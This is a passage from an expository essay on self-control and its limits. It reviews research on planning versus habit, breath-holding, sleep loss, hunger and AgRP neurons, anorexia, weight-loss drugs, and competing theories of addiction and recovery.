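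A smoker may refuse to stake a deposit on quitting because she can predict that she would lose it. Or she may underestimate how strong her cravings will be and see no need for a deposit. Precommitment requires her to know both what she wants now and how she is likely to behave later.

### Do planners allow for their own habits?

Theories of planning usually assume that a planner expects to carry out her plans. For someone with strong habits, this assumption can be expensive. Suppose the dieter is choosing between the street with the bakery and a slightly longer route. Walking past the bakery is worth 0.4, and going in is worth 0.27. The longer route is worth 0.37, because it also keeps her to her diet but takes a few more minutes. If she assumes that she will walk past, she should take the street with the bakery. But if there is a 30 per cent chance that habit will carry her through the door,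 that street is worth only

0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.27 = 0.361

and the longer route is better.

*Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities* (Moran, Keramati and Dolan, 2021) tested whether people make this kind of allowance. Participants played a game with pictures of four people, each of whom had a favourite animal and a favourite vegetable. Two of the people liked one animal and two liked another, but each liked a different vegetable. A player had two seconds to choose between two of the four people, and then received that person's animal and vegetable, either of which might come with treasure.

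Suppose a man in sunglasses and a child both like sheep. A player chooses the man, and the sheep brings treasure. If she plans, she will think better of both people, since either would bring her a sheep. But her stored values will change only for the man, because she chose him. The researchers could therefore use the animals to find out which person her stored values favored. They found that both planning and stored values influenced what people chose.

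After every ten rounds, the players could change the game. For instance, they might have to decide whether the man's vegetable or the child's would have a 75 per cent chance of treasure in the next few rounds, while the other had a 25 per cent chance. The game offered the man and the child equally often, so a player who expected to follow her plans perfectly had no reason to care which got the better odds. But a player who knew she was inclined to choose the man could give him the better odds, so that she would do well even when she chose without thinking.

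People tended to do this. Moran and colleagues checked several other explanations, such as people avoiding the trouble of learning new odds, and still needed to assume that players were allowing for their own tendencies. Players who relied more on stored values made more allowance for them, and players who made more allowance took longer to decide. The longer decision times suggest that making this allowance required some thought, although neither correlation can show causation.

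The players may not have been aware of any of this, and some might just have felt that the man deserved better odds. Adjusting the odds in a game with small prizes is also very different from deciding to keep no biscuits in the house. Still, the experiment shows that people can predict their own habits when they plan. They can then use a habit or an urge by directing it at something harmless, without having to overcome it.

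### Does self-control have to serve what a person values?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers decided in advance that choosing the larger, later sum of money or the healthier food counted as self-control. Philosophers disagree about whether self-control has to aim at something the person considers better.

On the usual view of self-control, which Koi calls the standard conception, people use it to act on a more valuable motive despite a competing, less valuable one. Koi argues for a broader definition, based on the philosopher Richard Holton's work, in which self-control means making one's behaviour fit one's intention despite a competing motive. The person need not think the intention is good.

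In an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Bruce's friends want him to help them break into a house. He thinks it would be better not to, but he decides to go along with them. Once inside, he is terrified and has to control himself to keep from running away. Bruce seems to be using the same ability as someone who controls her nerves before an operation. On the standard conception, though, this can't be self-control, because he thinks running away would be better.

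Koi thinks such cases are common and gives the example of a professional athlete who has concluded that she ought to retire but keeps up her painful training and strict diet. People also use self-control when they don't think either option is better. A man who decides to wash the dishes may have to stop himself from switching to the laundry, even if he thinks the two jobs matter equally. Koi argues that this is harder than resisting an ordinary temptation, because he can't strengthen his resolve by reminding himself that the dishes matter more.

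Mele replies that Bruce may have more than one aim. Bruce disapproves of the burglary, but he may also think it better to be brave than to panic, and in that respect he is doing what he values. Koi objects that anyone with enough imagination can redescribe any case this way, including those that seem to fit the standard conception best. For example, a dieter who refuses cake might really value the pleasure of eating it more than being thin, and be giving in to social pressure about how she ought to look.

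If staying in the house showed what Bruce really preferred, then everyone would always do what they prefer, including the dieter who eats the cake. Koi points out that acting on one's preferences would then be a feature of all behaviour and couldn't be what distinguishes self-control.

Researchers can apply Koi's definition without first working out what a person values most, which is often unclear even to that person. The definition also changes how to interpret some of the evidence, because a participant who takes €13 today instead of €28 in four months hasn't failed at anything if she never intended to wait. Hare and colleagues partly avoided this problem by recruiting people who said they were on a diet, but dieters don't necessarily intend to refuse every biscuit.

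Under both definitions, planning can override an urge in the sense of acting against it. Bruce is as afraid as anyone, but he stays where he is. His case shows that people can resist an urge even when their plan is unwise. The same ability could keep someone on a diet long after she decided it was harming her. Bruce may be staying for his friends' approval, however, so his case doesn't show that he has a motive independent of reward.

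## How long can people hold out against hunger, breathlessness and sleep?

Bruce has to control his fear only until the burglary is over, but a bodily need lasts until it is met, and it usually gets stronger in the meantime. How long a person can hold out depends partly on determination, but more on whether the body can meet the need without the person deciding to.

### Holding a breath

*Breath-holding and its breakpoint* (Parkes, 2006) reviews experiments in which people on dry land held their breath for as long as they could. In ordinary air they rarely lasted much more than a minute. The attempt usually ended with an involuntary breath, at a moment researchers call the breakpoint. Measurements from five people who started with full lungs show that the breakpoint comes well before the person is in danger.

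| Gas pressure in the lungs (millimetres of mercury) | Normal | At the breakpoint | When people lose consciousness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxygen | about 100 | 62 | below about 27 |
| Carbon dioxide | about 40 | 54 | 90 to 120 |

Oxygen had fallen about halfway to the level at which people pass out, and carbon dioxide had risen less than a third of the way. Even after much longer breath-holds, researchers have seen no obvious impairment in thinking.

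The brainstem produces the rhythm of breathing, and this rhythm continues when people hold their breath by keeping the chest still. The heart normally speeds up slightly with each breath in, mainly because of the same rhythm, and this variation continues from the start of a breath-hold. Later the diaphragm, the muscle under the lungs, begins to contract against the held chest. *The application of breath-holding in sports* calls the time before the first contraction the easy-going phase and the time after it the struggle phase. How long the struggle phase lasts depends on a person's will as well as their physiology.

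Willpower and attention do make some difference. In experiments that Parkes cites, distraction lengthened breath-holds by 13 to 19 per cent, and repeated attempts lengthened them by 37 per cent. According to *Wavelet Analysis of Respiratory Muscle sEMG Signals during the Physiological Breakpoint*, only highly trained breath-holders reach the body's real limits. But someone who managed to suppress the final breath would eventually faint. She would then no longer be holding her chest still, and the rhythm that had never stopped could start her breathing again. (Under water, that breath could drown her.)

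Fowler showed in 1954 that the levels of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the blood can't fully explain the breakpoint. When eight people reached it, he let them take eight breaths of a gas with so little oxygen and so much carbon dioxide that it made those levels worse. The breaths still relieved the urge to breathe, and people could immediately hold their breath for another 20 seconds.

The relief may come from moving the diaphragm. Parkes suggests in *So what does cause the breakpoint of breath-holding?* that a long breath-hold restricts the muscle's blood supply and that briefly relaxing it restores the flow, though he calls the idea largely speculative. In the 1960s, two volunteers let researchers paralyse almost all their muscles and then switch off the ventilator. They reported no distress in the roughly four minutes before the researchers switched it back on. Another team later repeated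 this with three people, who felt severely breathless after about as long as in a usual breath-hold.

Five patients with a rare condition that leaves them apparently unable to sense carbon dioxide or a lack of oxygen held their breath almost twice as long as other people. The experimenters had to tell four of them to breathe. The patients presumably knew that people need air, but without the urge to breathe, they couldn't tell when to stop. They may also have trusted the experimenters to keep them safe.

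### Staying awake

A person who wants to stay awake has even less control, because she may not notice when she fails. In *Age-related vulnerability to sleep deprivation is task dependent*, researchers kept 34 people awake overnight and recorded electrical activity from their scalps. They found 469 microsleeps, 463 of them when people had been awake for 18 to 26 hours. But 15 of the 34 people had none during that time.

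A microsleep is a burst of sleep-like brain activity that lasts up to 15 seconds. According to *Sleepiness as a Local Phenomenon*, the person's eyes may stay open and her head may not nod, but she may do worse at a task such as simulated driving. Effort doesn't reliably prevent these lapses. In *Acute sleep loss increases CNS health biomarkers*, participants were told to sit with their eyes closed for two minutes without falling asleep, and they were less able to stay awake after losing a night's sleep.

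Effort does help people stay awake for a while. *Mathematical Models for Sleep-Wake Dynamics* discusses a model in which one group of neurons keeps a person awake, another promotes sleep, and each inhibits the other. As the pressure to sleep builds up, the first group needs more and more extra stimulation to keep the person awake. The model's inventors call this extra stimulation "wake effort", and the amount they calculated agreed well with how sleepy people said they felt.

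With enough help, people can resist sleep for days. Randy Gardner, a schoolboy in San Diego, stayed awake for about 11 days in the winter of 1963–64 while friends and researchers kept him busy. But nobody recorded his brain activity continuously, so he may have had many microsleeps that went unnoticed.

Breaking a diet takes an action, such as walking into a bakery, but a tired person can fall asleep just by no longer trying to stay awake.

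### Refusing food

The brain can restart breathing and bring on sleep without a decision, but a person has to decide to pick up food, put it in her mouth and chew. The hypothalamus can make food more attractive and going without it more unpleasant, but it can't force her to eat, so she can refuse food until she dies.

In 1981, republicans held in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland went on hunger strike to demand, in effect, that the British government treat them as political prisoners. They joined the strike at intervals, and ten of them died. Others survived because their families authorised medical treatment after the strikers had lost consciousness.

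The strike is strong evidence that people can act against an innate urge, even at the cost of their lives. The prisoners had food available, knew what would happen if they refused it, and kept refusing for weeks. But nobody measured how hungry they were, and appetite may change as starvation advances, so we can't say how strong the urge was near the end. They also had their comrades' support and had committed themselves publicly, which would have made it harder to change their minds.

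A breath-holder who faints will usually start breathing again, but an unconscious hunger striker still can't eat. Someone else has to decide whether to keep him alive, as the families did.

### The neurons that make animals hungry

Much of the drive to eat comes from a small group of cells in the hypothalamus called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. They become more active as an animal goes without food, partly because body fat releases less of the hormone leptin.

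In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), researchers made AGRP neurons in mice sensitive to light and switched them on. Activating only 800 of them made the mice eat voraciously within minutes, and activating more made them eat more. The mice needed no practice, and they went for food rather than water. Other experiments have found the same effect in mice that were already full.

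Destroying AgRP neurons has had less consistent effects. *AgRP neuron activity enhances reward-related consummatory behaviors during energy deficit in mice* notes that adult mice without them stop eating altogether in some experiments but not in others. Other circuits can probably drive eating too.

Oddly, AgRP neurons fall quiet within seconds when a hungry mouse sees or smells food, often before it takes a bite. *Sustained NPY signaling enables AgRP neurons to drive feeding* proposes that the neurons leave behind a chemical signal that outlasts their activity. This would explain why mice still eat a lot when researchers stimulate the neurons briefly and stop before providing food, as in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*.

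Researchers disagree about whether AgRP neurons work by making food attractive or by making hunger unpleasant. *Obesity*, a review of causes and treatment, cites evidence that activating them is rewarding when food is available and unpleasant when it isn't, so the two views are compatible. A person who refuses food might then find hunger unpleasant even with a full plate in front of her, as if there were no food.

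In *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* (2026), Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues found that AgRP neurons also strengthened dopamine responses to food in mice and weakened responses to other rewards. If the same is true of people, hunger would make the dieter's plan harder to keep by making the bun more attractive and perhaps the dress less so.

### Hunger against pain and fear

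Hunger competes with other innate urges as well as with plans. The Transmitter's *Should I stay (and eat) or should I go?* describes experiments from Nicholas Betley's lab in which hungry mice spent less time than other mice licking an inflamed paw. Activating about 300 AgRP neurons that connect to an area involved in pain almost completely stopped this kind of lasting pain. But hunger didn't change how the mice reacted to brief pain from heat or pressure. This makes sense for an animal that has to find food while an old injury heals but must still react to a new one.

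People may not show the same division. In *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing* (2014), Wright, Li and colleagues gave 14 people brief painful laser pulses, once after an overnight fast and once after a large breakfast. When hungry, they rated the pain lower at first, but the difference soon disappeared.

Fear is harder for hunger to overcome. In unpublished work from Betley's laboratory, mice that smelled a predator looked for food only when the researchers activated a large number of AgRP neurons, and the number varied between animals. Betley told The Transmitter that at full activation, mice "will overcome a lot of fear". Another group found that active AgRP neurons weakened anxiety signals in one part of the brain.

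Mice that are both hungry and thirsty switch back and forth between food and water. Researchers at Stanford could predict a mouse's next choice from activity across its brain before it saw the options. A determined person may also be unlikely to give in to temptation at one moment and much more likely to an hour later, without having changed her mind.

### What months of hunger do to people

In 1944 and 1945, Ancel Keys and his colleagues at the University of Minnesota studied 36 healthy men who had volunteered to go hungry. The researchers wanted to learn how to help starving people after the war. They gave the men far too little food for 24 weeks and then fed them properly again.

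Within two months the men had begun to lose their good humour, according to *Similarities and differences regarding acute anorexia nervosa and semi-starvation*. They became irritable and indecisive, couldn't concentrate, and spent more time alone because dealing with others was "too tiring". Some went on impulsive spending sprees or took dangerous risks, according to *Does Hunger Contribute to Socioeconomic Gradients in Behavior?* *Verifying Feighner's Hypothesis* quotes a participant who had expected the physical effects but not "the total occupation with the idea of food".

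Four of the men developed severe psychological symptoms, and the researchers then disqualified them. The rest stayed in the experiment, which suggests that with supervision, people can stick to a decision to go hungry for months. But making that decision didn't enable the men to control their thoughts and moods.

Hunger on this scale may also weaken the abilities people need to resist it. A night without food made little difference to planning in van Swieten and colleagues' rocket game, but the men in Minnesota had trouble making decisions and controlling their impulses, both of which matter for keeping to a plan. The Minnesota experiment had no comparison group of men who lived the same way but ate normally, so months of confinement and routine may have caused some of the changes. Still, the symptoms mostly went away when the men had enough to eat. *Might Starvation-Induced Adaptations in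 Muscle Mass, Muscle Morphology and Muscle Function Contribute* reports that their depression scores also returned to normal.

### Is anorexia nervosa a victory over hunger?

Anorexia nervosa is a sometimes fatal illness in which people restrict what they eat despite being dangerously undernourished. It can look like extreme self-control, and some patients experience it that way, at least early on, but researchers disagree about whether it is.

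Alternatively, restriction may become a habit. *Neurobiological model of the persistence of anorexia nervosa* proposes that people first learn to restrict their eating because it brings rewards, such as compliments or a sense of achievement, and that it becomes automatic with repetition. Karin Foerde and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2015. They scanned the brains of women with anorexia and healthy women during a food-choice task much like the one Hare and colleagues gave dieters. The women with anorexia showed more activity in the dorsal striatum, the upper part of the striatum, which researchers associate with habits.

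This evidence is indirect, because the dorsal striatum does more than control habits. According to *Altered value-based decision-making in anorexia nervosa*, patients who had regained weight no longer differed reliably from healthy people in this activity, but they still chose food in much the same way as before. The difference in activity may therefore have been an effect of starvation rather than the cause of the choices. Devaluation tests are more direct. In 2016, Lauren Godier and colleagues gave such tests to people with anorexia and found no general tendency towards habit, though a person could still have unusually strong habits about food alone.

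Hunger and reward may also work differently in anorexia. *What influences food choices in anorexia nervosa?* links the illness with a failure to recognise hunger and suggests that AgRP neurons are involved. If so, patients may not be resisting the same urge that a healthy person would feel. Many also find food frightening, so refusing it may bring relief. But researchers can't record from individual AgRP neurons in patients as they do in mice, and starvation changes the brain so much that it is hard to know which differences were there before it.

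Each of the three explanations may be right about some patients, or about different stages of the illness. But if restriction has become automatic, or food has become frightening, a patient who has decided to recover needs self-control to eat, because she has a strong urge not to. Her illness is then better evidence that a good plan is hard to carry out than that planning can override hunger.

### Keeping weight off

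Most dieters are much less hungry than the men in Minnesota were, but they have to cope with hunger for much longer. Losing fat lowers leptin, which leaves the AgRP neurons more active. In 2011 Priya Sumithran and colleagues reported that a year after people had lost weight on a diet, several hormones that affect appetite had not returned to their earlier levels, and people still felt hungrier than before the diet.

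Many people now use drugs that reduce hunger. The best known, semaglutide and tirzepatide, imitate hormones that the gut releases after a meal, including GLP-1. People who take them also get full sooner, so they need less willpower to eat less.

*Weight regain after cessation of medication for weight management* (West, Scragg and colleagues, 2026) combined 37 studies of what happens when people stop taking weight-loss drugs. It compared the results with earlier trials of programmes that helped people change their diet and exercise.

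| Treatment | Average weight loss by the end | Average regain per month | Projected return to starting weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diet and exercise programmes | 5.1 kg | 0.1 kg | 3.9 years |
| All weight-loss drugs | 8.3 kg | 0.4 kg | 1.7 years |
| Semaglutide and tirzepatide only | 14.7 kg | 0.8 kg | 1.5 years |

The last column is less certain than the others because it assumes that people keep regaining weight at a steady rate. For semaglutide and tirzepatide, the studies followed people for no more than a year after treatment. *Trajectory of weight regain after cessation of GLP-1 receptor agonists* fitted a curve instead of a straight line. It estimates that people regain 60 per cent of the lost weight in the first year, then regain more slowly and level off below their starting weight. West and colleagues estimate that people regain 9.9 kg of the 14.7 kg they lost in the first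 year, or about 67 per cent, so the two analyses mainly disagree about what happens later. Both report averages, and a small proportion of people keep the weight off.

The SURMOUNT-4 trial tested more directly what happens when people stop taking a weight-loss drug. Everyone took tirzepatide for 36 weeks and lost 20.9 per cent of their weight on average. The researchers then switched half of them to a placebo without telling them. *Do Patients Receiving GLP-1 Receptor Agonists for Weight Loss Require Structured Dietetic* reports that people on the placebo regained 14 per cent, while those who stayed on the drug lost another 5.5 per cent. Both groups had volunteered for the same trial and had the same reasons to keep the weight off, so a difference in determination is unlikely to explain the different results.

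It is less clear why people regain weight faster after drugs than after diet programmes. Dimitrios Koutoukidis, one of West's colleagues, said in Oxford Health BRC's *stopping weight loss drugs linked to faster regain than ending diet programmes* that drug users may not have practised the strategies they need once the drug is gone. If so, teaching them those strategies should slow the regain, but West and colleagues found no evidence that such support, during treatment or afterwards, did so. The comparison is also indirect, because the drugs and the programmes were tested in separate trials with somewhat different participants.

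### The same choice every morning

The invented bakery figures show how a small, lasting increase in hunger could undo a diet. Walking past was worth 0.4 to the dieter. Going in was worth 0.9 × (the taste's value − 0.7), because she had a 90 per cent chance of getting a bun and valued breaking her diet at −0.7. Suppose that losing weight raises the taste's value to her from 1 to 1.2, and that a drug would lower it to 0.8.

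| Dieter's state | Value of the bun's taste | Value of going in | Value of walking past |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before losing weight | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| After losing weight, without a drug | 1.2 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| After losing weight, with a drug | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

In all three rows, she cares about her diet just as much and foresees the consequences just as well. In the second row, she could still walk past on any given morning, for example if a friend were with her or if she had just bought the dress, but she would need an extra reason like that every time.

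Even a very reliable person will sometimes fail. Suppose the dieter resists a bun on 95 per cent of mornings, and each morning is independent of the others. She has a 60 per cent chance of resisting ten mornings in a row, but only about 3 chances in a million of resisting through a working year of 250. A hunger strike ends with the first proper meal, whereas a diet can still work if she eats a dozen buns a year. It is less likely to work if persistent hunger lowers her success rate to 70 per cent, because she would then eat about 75 buns a year and could gain weight despite resisting on most mornings.

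With the drug, she avoids many of those struggles. Semaglutide and tirzepatide are injected weekly, so she only has to decide once a week, and she can do that at home, away from the bun. This is more like precommitment than willpower, and it overrides the urge by weakening it. But the drug works only while she keeps taking it, and about half of the people who start GLP-1 drugs stop within a year, often because of side effects, cost or limited access.

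## Does addiction show that planning has lost control?

An occasional bun does a dieter little harm, but someone addicted to heroin or alcohol can lose her job, family or life by giving in, and often knows this while doing it. Researchers generally call drug use an addiction when it continues despite serious harm, often after the person has tried to stop.

Watson, de Wit and colleagues (2012), in *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances*, call it a paradox that people go on seeking drugs when they explicitly want to stop. Although this looks like an urge defeating foresight, there are three possible explanations, each with its own theory. A drinker who buys another bottle could be unable to act on what she knows, she could be acting without thinking, or she may have decided that a drink is the best thing available to her tonight.

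### "Wanting" more without "liking" more

In 1993 Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that drugs can increase "wanting" without increasing "liking". In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024), they base this theory on their finding that dopamine produces "wanting" but not pleasure. In vulnerable people, repeated bouts of drug use make the dopamine system react more strongly to the drug and to anything that signals it. This change, called sensitisation, can last for months or years after they stop. Cues such as a lighter or a familiar bar then make them "want" the drug intensely, even if they enjoy it less than they used to.

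According to an older theory, addicted people take drugs mainly to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge accept that many do, but point out that people often relapse long after withdrawal has passed, and that cocaine is addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms can be fairly mild.

The formula for the rats that suddenly wanted salt can also describe sensitisation. Its κ term represents how the body's current state affects a cue's pull. Suppose a lighter has a learned value of 1 for a smoker. If sensitisation raises κ from 1 to 10, the lighter's pull rises from 1 to about 3.3, even though she has learned nothing new about how good cigarettes are. A salt appetite passes once the body has enough sodium, but sensitisation may persist.

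On this account, the smoker's planning may work normally. She can correctly predict that the cigarette will be disappointing and bad for her, and still feel drawn to it. The pull also comes and goes, because the sensitised system reacts in bursts to cues, vivid images and stress. Robinson and Berridge give the example of flight attendants who smoke. They typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they can't have one, but start to crave one as landing approaches.

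"Wanting" may be unconscious. In research that the psychologist Marian Fischman described, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and often insisted they had tried them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. They can't have been planning to get an effect they didn't notice. But they gave up nothing by pressing that button, so the result doesn't show that unconscious "wanting" can override a plan.

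Some of the best evidence that dopamine can cause such urges in people comes from Parkinson's disease, which doctors treat with drugs that boost dopamine's effects. In 2010, a team led by Daniel Weintraub published a survey of 3,090 patients. Among those taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors, 17 per cent had a problem with gambling, shopping, sex or eating, compared with 7 per cent of the other patients. The researchers didn't assign treatments at random, but the urges often fade when doctors reduce the dose.

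Robinson and Berridge don't claim that everyone who uses drugs becomes sensitised. They cite an estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted. Much of the early research on sensitisation used stimulants. A recent paper, *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, examines whether the theory extends to opioids such as heroin.

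### Taking a drug out of habit

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins have argued that drug use starts as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit. In an example from Watson and colleagues, a teenager at a party goes to the bar because drinking makes her feel sociable. After enough parties, just being at a party sends her there, whether or not she would enjoy a drink. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* summarises the proposed brain changes, in which the dorsal striatum becomes more involved and the prefrontal cortex regulates behaviour less. On this account, planning plays a smaller part in drug use because the cue triggers the action directly.

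Some drug use clearly fits this description. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, and the visitor pointed out that Guthrie was smoking. He always lit up after eating and had done so without noticing. But Robinson and Berridge argue that such lapses don't explain compulsion, because they happen when people aren't paying attention and Guthrie could simply have put the cigarette out.

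They also point out that an addicted person may have to raise money, find a dealer and negotiate a purchase, with new obstacles every day. Habit may explain a routine action like lighting a cigarette, but it can't explain how a smoker finds an open shop at two in the morning. In 2018, researchers in Robinson's laboratory made rats solve a different puzzle each day to get cocaine, so that the rats couldn't rely on a fixed routine. The rats still developed signs of addiction.

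### Choosing a drug

The psychologist Gene Heyman argues in his book *Addiction* (2009) that addicted people choose to take drugs, and that each choice can seem reasonable even though the overall result is terrible. In an invented example, an evening of drinking is worth 9 to a man who hasn't drunk lately, and a sober evening is worth 7. Each evening he drank out of the past ten lowers both values by 0.5, because he is more tired, has less money and gets on worse with his family.

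| Drinking evenings in the past ten | Value of drinking tonight | Value of staying sober tonight | Average evening if he keeps this up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

If he considers only tonight, drinking is always better by 2 points, so he drinks every night and his evenings are worth 4. If he compares whole patterns, he will see that staying sober makes his evenings worth 7. His mistake is to treat each evening as a separate decision. He can ruin his life this way without an irresistible urge, and he may be predicting each evening accurately. Treating one choice as a precedent, which is how Ainslie suggests people resist temptation, would help him avoid this mistake.

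Lee Hogarth, another psychologist, emphasizes distress more. He argues that addicted people value drugs unusually highly, particularly when they are miserable, and take them to feel better. Someone who drinks to dull her grief is still planning, even though drinking may make her grief worse later.

The accounts can overlap, but they make different predictions about what should change drug use.

| Account | What planning does | What should reduce drug use |
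| --- | --- | --- |
| Incentive sensitisation | Foresees the harm, but has to compete with a pull that ignores it | Avoiding cues or weakening "wanting" |
| Habit | Little, unless the person notices what she is doing | Breaking the routine; making the drug less valuable should have little effect |
| Choice | Controls drug use, but looks at too short a period or aims at relief | Better alternatives, higher costs or less distress |

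### What if the drug loses its value?

The habit account predicts that an addicted person will keep working for a drug after it has become less valuable to her. Watson and colleagues describe two experiments that tested this in smokers. In one, Hogarth and Henry Chase had them read health warnings. In the other, Hogarth gave them nicotine replacement, which reduces the need for a cigarette. Both made smokers work less for cigarettes, as they would if they were planning.

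However, a cue associated with cigarettes made them respond more for cigarettes, even after the warnings or the nicotine. A cue that predicts a reward makes someone more likely to perform an action that earns it, which psychologists call Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer. Watson and colleagues suggest that the cue brings the cigarette to mind but not its current value. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the lever attracted the rats only when they needed salt.

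These results support parts of two accounts. The warnings affected what the smokers planned and did, but they didn't remove the cue's push in the other direction. This is some of the clearest evidence that a cue can work against what a smoker knows.

Results from people with more severe addictions are mixed. In 2016 Karen Ersche and colleagues found that, after long training, 72 people addicted to cocaine were more likely than 53 people who weren't to keep responding for outcomes that no longer earned them points. But Hogarth and colleagues found in 2019 that people in treatment for drug problems adjusted normally when an outcome lost its value, and Tim van Timmeren and colleagues reported the same of people with alcohol use disorder in 2020. These experiments generally used points or ordinary rewards, so they can't rule out a strong habit that involves only the drug. But they count against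 the idea that addiction generally destroys people's ability to act on the value of an outcome.

### Taking drugs despite punishment

Some rats keep seeking cocaine even when doing so brings electric shocks. In 2004 Véronique Deroche-Gamonet and colleagues let rats take cocaine for about three months and looked for three signs of addiction: trouble stopping when the drug was unavailable, willingness to work very hard for it, and persistence despite shocks. About 17 per cent of the rats showed all three.

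In 2013 Billy Chen and colleagues found that part of the prefrontal cortex was less active in rats that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. When the researchers used light to stimulate that area, the rats sought cocaine less. When they inhibited it in other rats, those rats sought cocaine more. This is better evidence of impaired control than a brain scan, because changing the activity changed the behaviour.

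Still, a rat may persist because it values cocaine enough to put up with the shock, or because it hasn't understood that its own action causes the shock. Philip Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and Gavan McNally have found that this kind of misunderstanding explains some of the differences in how well rats and people respond to punishment. A rat that misunderstood the cause of the shock would be planning with a poor model of the world, and stronger self-control wouldn't help.

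Researchers can also make the drug unpleasant. *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* found that cues for alcohol increased drinking even when the alcohol contained bitter quinine. This fits incentive sensitisation, because the quinine should have reduced "liking" while the cue increased "wanting". But the quinine changed only the taste, and a drinker may still find alcohol's other effects worthwhile.

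Whether rats take a drug also depends heavily on what else is available. Magalie Lenoir and colleagues reported in 2007 that 94 per cent of their rats preferred water sweetened with saccharin to cocaine. In 2018 Marco Venniro and colleagues gave rats a choice between a drug and time with another rat. The rats nearly always chose the other rat, even after taking a lot of methamphetamine, but many went back to the drug when the researchers delayed access to the other rat or punished them for choosing it. Many rats that look compulsive in an empty cage may therefore be taking the drug because they have no better alternative.

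A rat is shocked at once, whereas a drinker's liver disease may take twenty years to develop, and many drinkers never get it. A person who discounts the future steeply could keep drinking without having lost any ability to act on consequences that matter to her now.

### Most people eventually stop

Surveys of the general population show that most people with an addiction recover. If addiction permanently destroyed control, recovery without help should be rare. In 2011 Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues used a large survey of American adults to estimate how long people remained dependent on various drugs.

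| Drug | Years until half had stopped being dependent | Estimated share who stop at some point in their lives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nicotine | about 26 | 84% |
| Alcohol | about 14 | 91% |
| Cannabis | about 6 | 97% |
| Cocaine | about 5 | 99% |

Most people who stop being dependent on alcohol do so without treatment. Deborah Dawson and colleagues studied 4,422 Americans who had become dependent on alcohol more than a year earlier. Only 25 per cent were still dependent, and only about 26 per cent had ever had treatment.

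Circumstances can matter even more than time. Lee Robins followed American soldiers who came home from Vietnam in 1971. About a fifth had been addicted to heroin or other opioids there. About half of the addicted men used heroin again in the United States, but only 12 per cent became addicted again within three years, often briefly. The men had left behind cheap heroin, the war and most of the cues they associated with the drug. Each of the three accounts can explain some of these findings, but the findings are hard to reconcile with a permanent loss of control.

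The surveys probably make recovery look easier than it is. They miss people who have died, and usually those in prison or homeless. They also rely on memory, and the lifetime figures are projections. More importantly, a person who stops after five years may have tried and failed many times. Her eventual success shows that she could stop under some conditions, but it doesn't show that she could have stopped whenever she liked.

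Robinson and Berridge agree that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. They suggest that many of these people never became strongly sensitised. That may be true, but if researchers infer sensitisation from a failure to stop, no amount of recovery could count against the theory. To test the theory, they would need to measure sensitisation first and then see who recovers.

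### Paying people not to take drugs

Paying addicted people to abstain is a more direct test of whether they can respond to consequences. In this treatment, called contingency management, people usually receive vouchers or prizes when a urine test shows that they haven't used a drug.

In 1994 Stephen Higgins and colleagues gave 40 people addicted to cocaine the same counselling and also offered half of them vouchers. Over 24 weeks, the longest period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks for those who could earn vouchers and 6.0 weeks for the others. In 2005 Nancy Petry and colleagues tested a cheaper version with 415 people who used stimulants. Some of them could draw for prizes when they passed drug tests, and the prizes cost about $200 per person. About 19 per cent of those offered prizes abstained for the full 12 weeks, compared with 5 per cent of those who got only usual care.

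Kenneth Silverman and colleagues then tested different voucher values on patients who had kept using cocaine during an earlier voucher programme. They offered each patient three nine-week periods in varying order. The vouchers were worth nothing in one period, up to $382 in total in another, and up to $3,480 in the third. Of the 22 patients who went through all three, 45 per cent went at least four weeks without cocaine when the vouchers were worth most. Only one went more than two weeks without it for the smaller amount, and none did when the vouchers were worth nothing.

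These patients had looked as though they couldn't stop, but nearly half could when they were paid enough. If an urge were impossible to resist, the size of the payment would make no difference. The other half didn't go four weeks without cocaine even for $3,480, which could mean that they had lost control or that the vouchers weren't worth the effort to them. No experiment can offer every possible sum, so it is hard to prove that anyone is completely unable to stop.

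The payments also come sooner than the ordinary benefits of quitting. A voucher arrives within days of a clean test, while better health or a repaired marriage may take years. This may be why a few hundred dollars can lead people to quit when much larger benefits have not.

The effect shrinks when the payments stop. In 2014 Lois Benishek and colleagues combined trials of prizes and found an effect size (d) of 0.46 at the end of treatment and 0.33 up to three months later. At six months it was −0.09, which is no reliable difference. But in 2021 Meredith Ginley and colleagues combined 23 trials with objective drug tests and found that the odds of abstinence were still 22 per cent higher about six months after payments ended. A trial with smokers, published by Kevin Volpp and colleagues in 2009, also found a lasting benefit. The researchers offered half of 878 employees of a large company up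 to $750 to quit. At the main follow-up, 14.7 per cent of those offered money had quit, compared with 5.0 per cent of the rest. Six months later, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 per cent.

Many people relapse when the vouchers end. This fits the choice account, because the reason to abstain has gone, but it also fits incentive sensitisation, because the urge to use the drug would remain. Still, addicted people can abstain for payment and can go into remission, which together make a general loss of control unlikely. For most of them, control seems to take a lot of effort and to be unreliable. Even in someone who has abstained for months, it can fail for a few minutes in front of a cue, which may be long enough to start a relapse.

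### Does a stronger bias make quitting harder?

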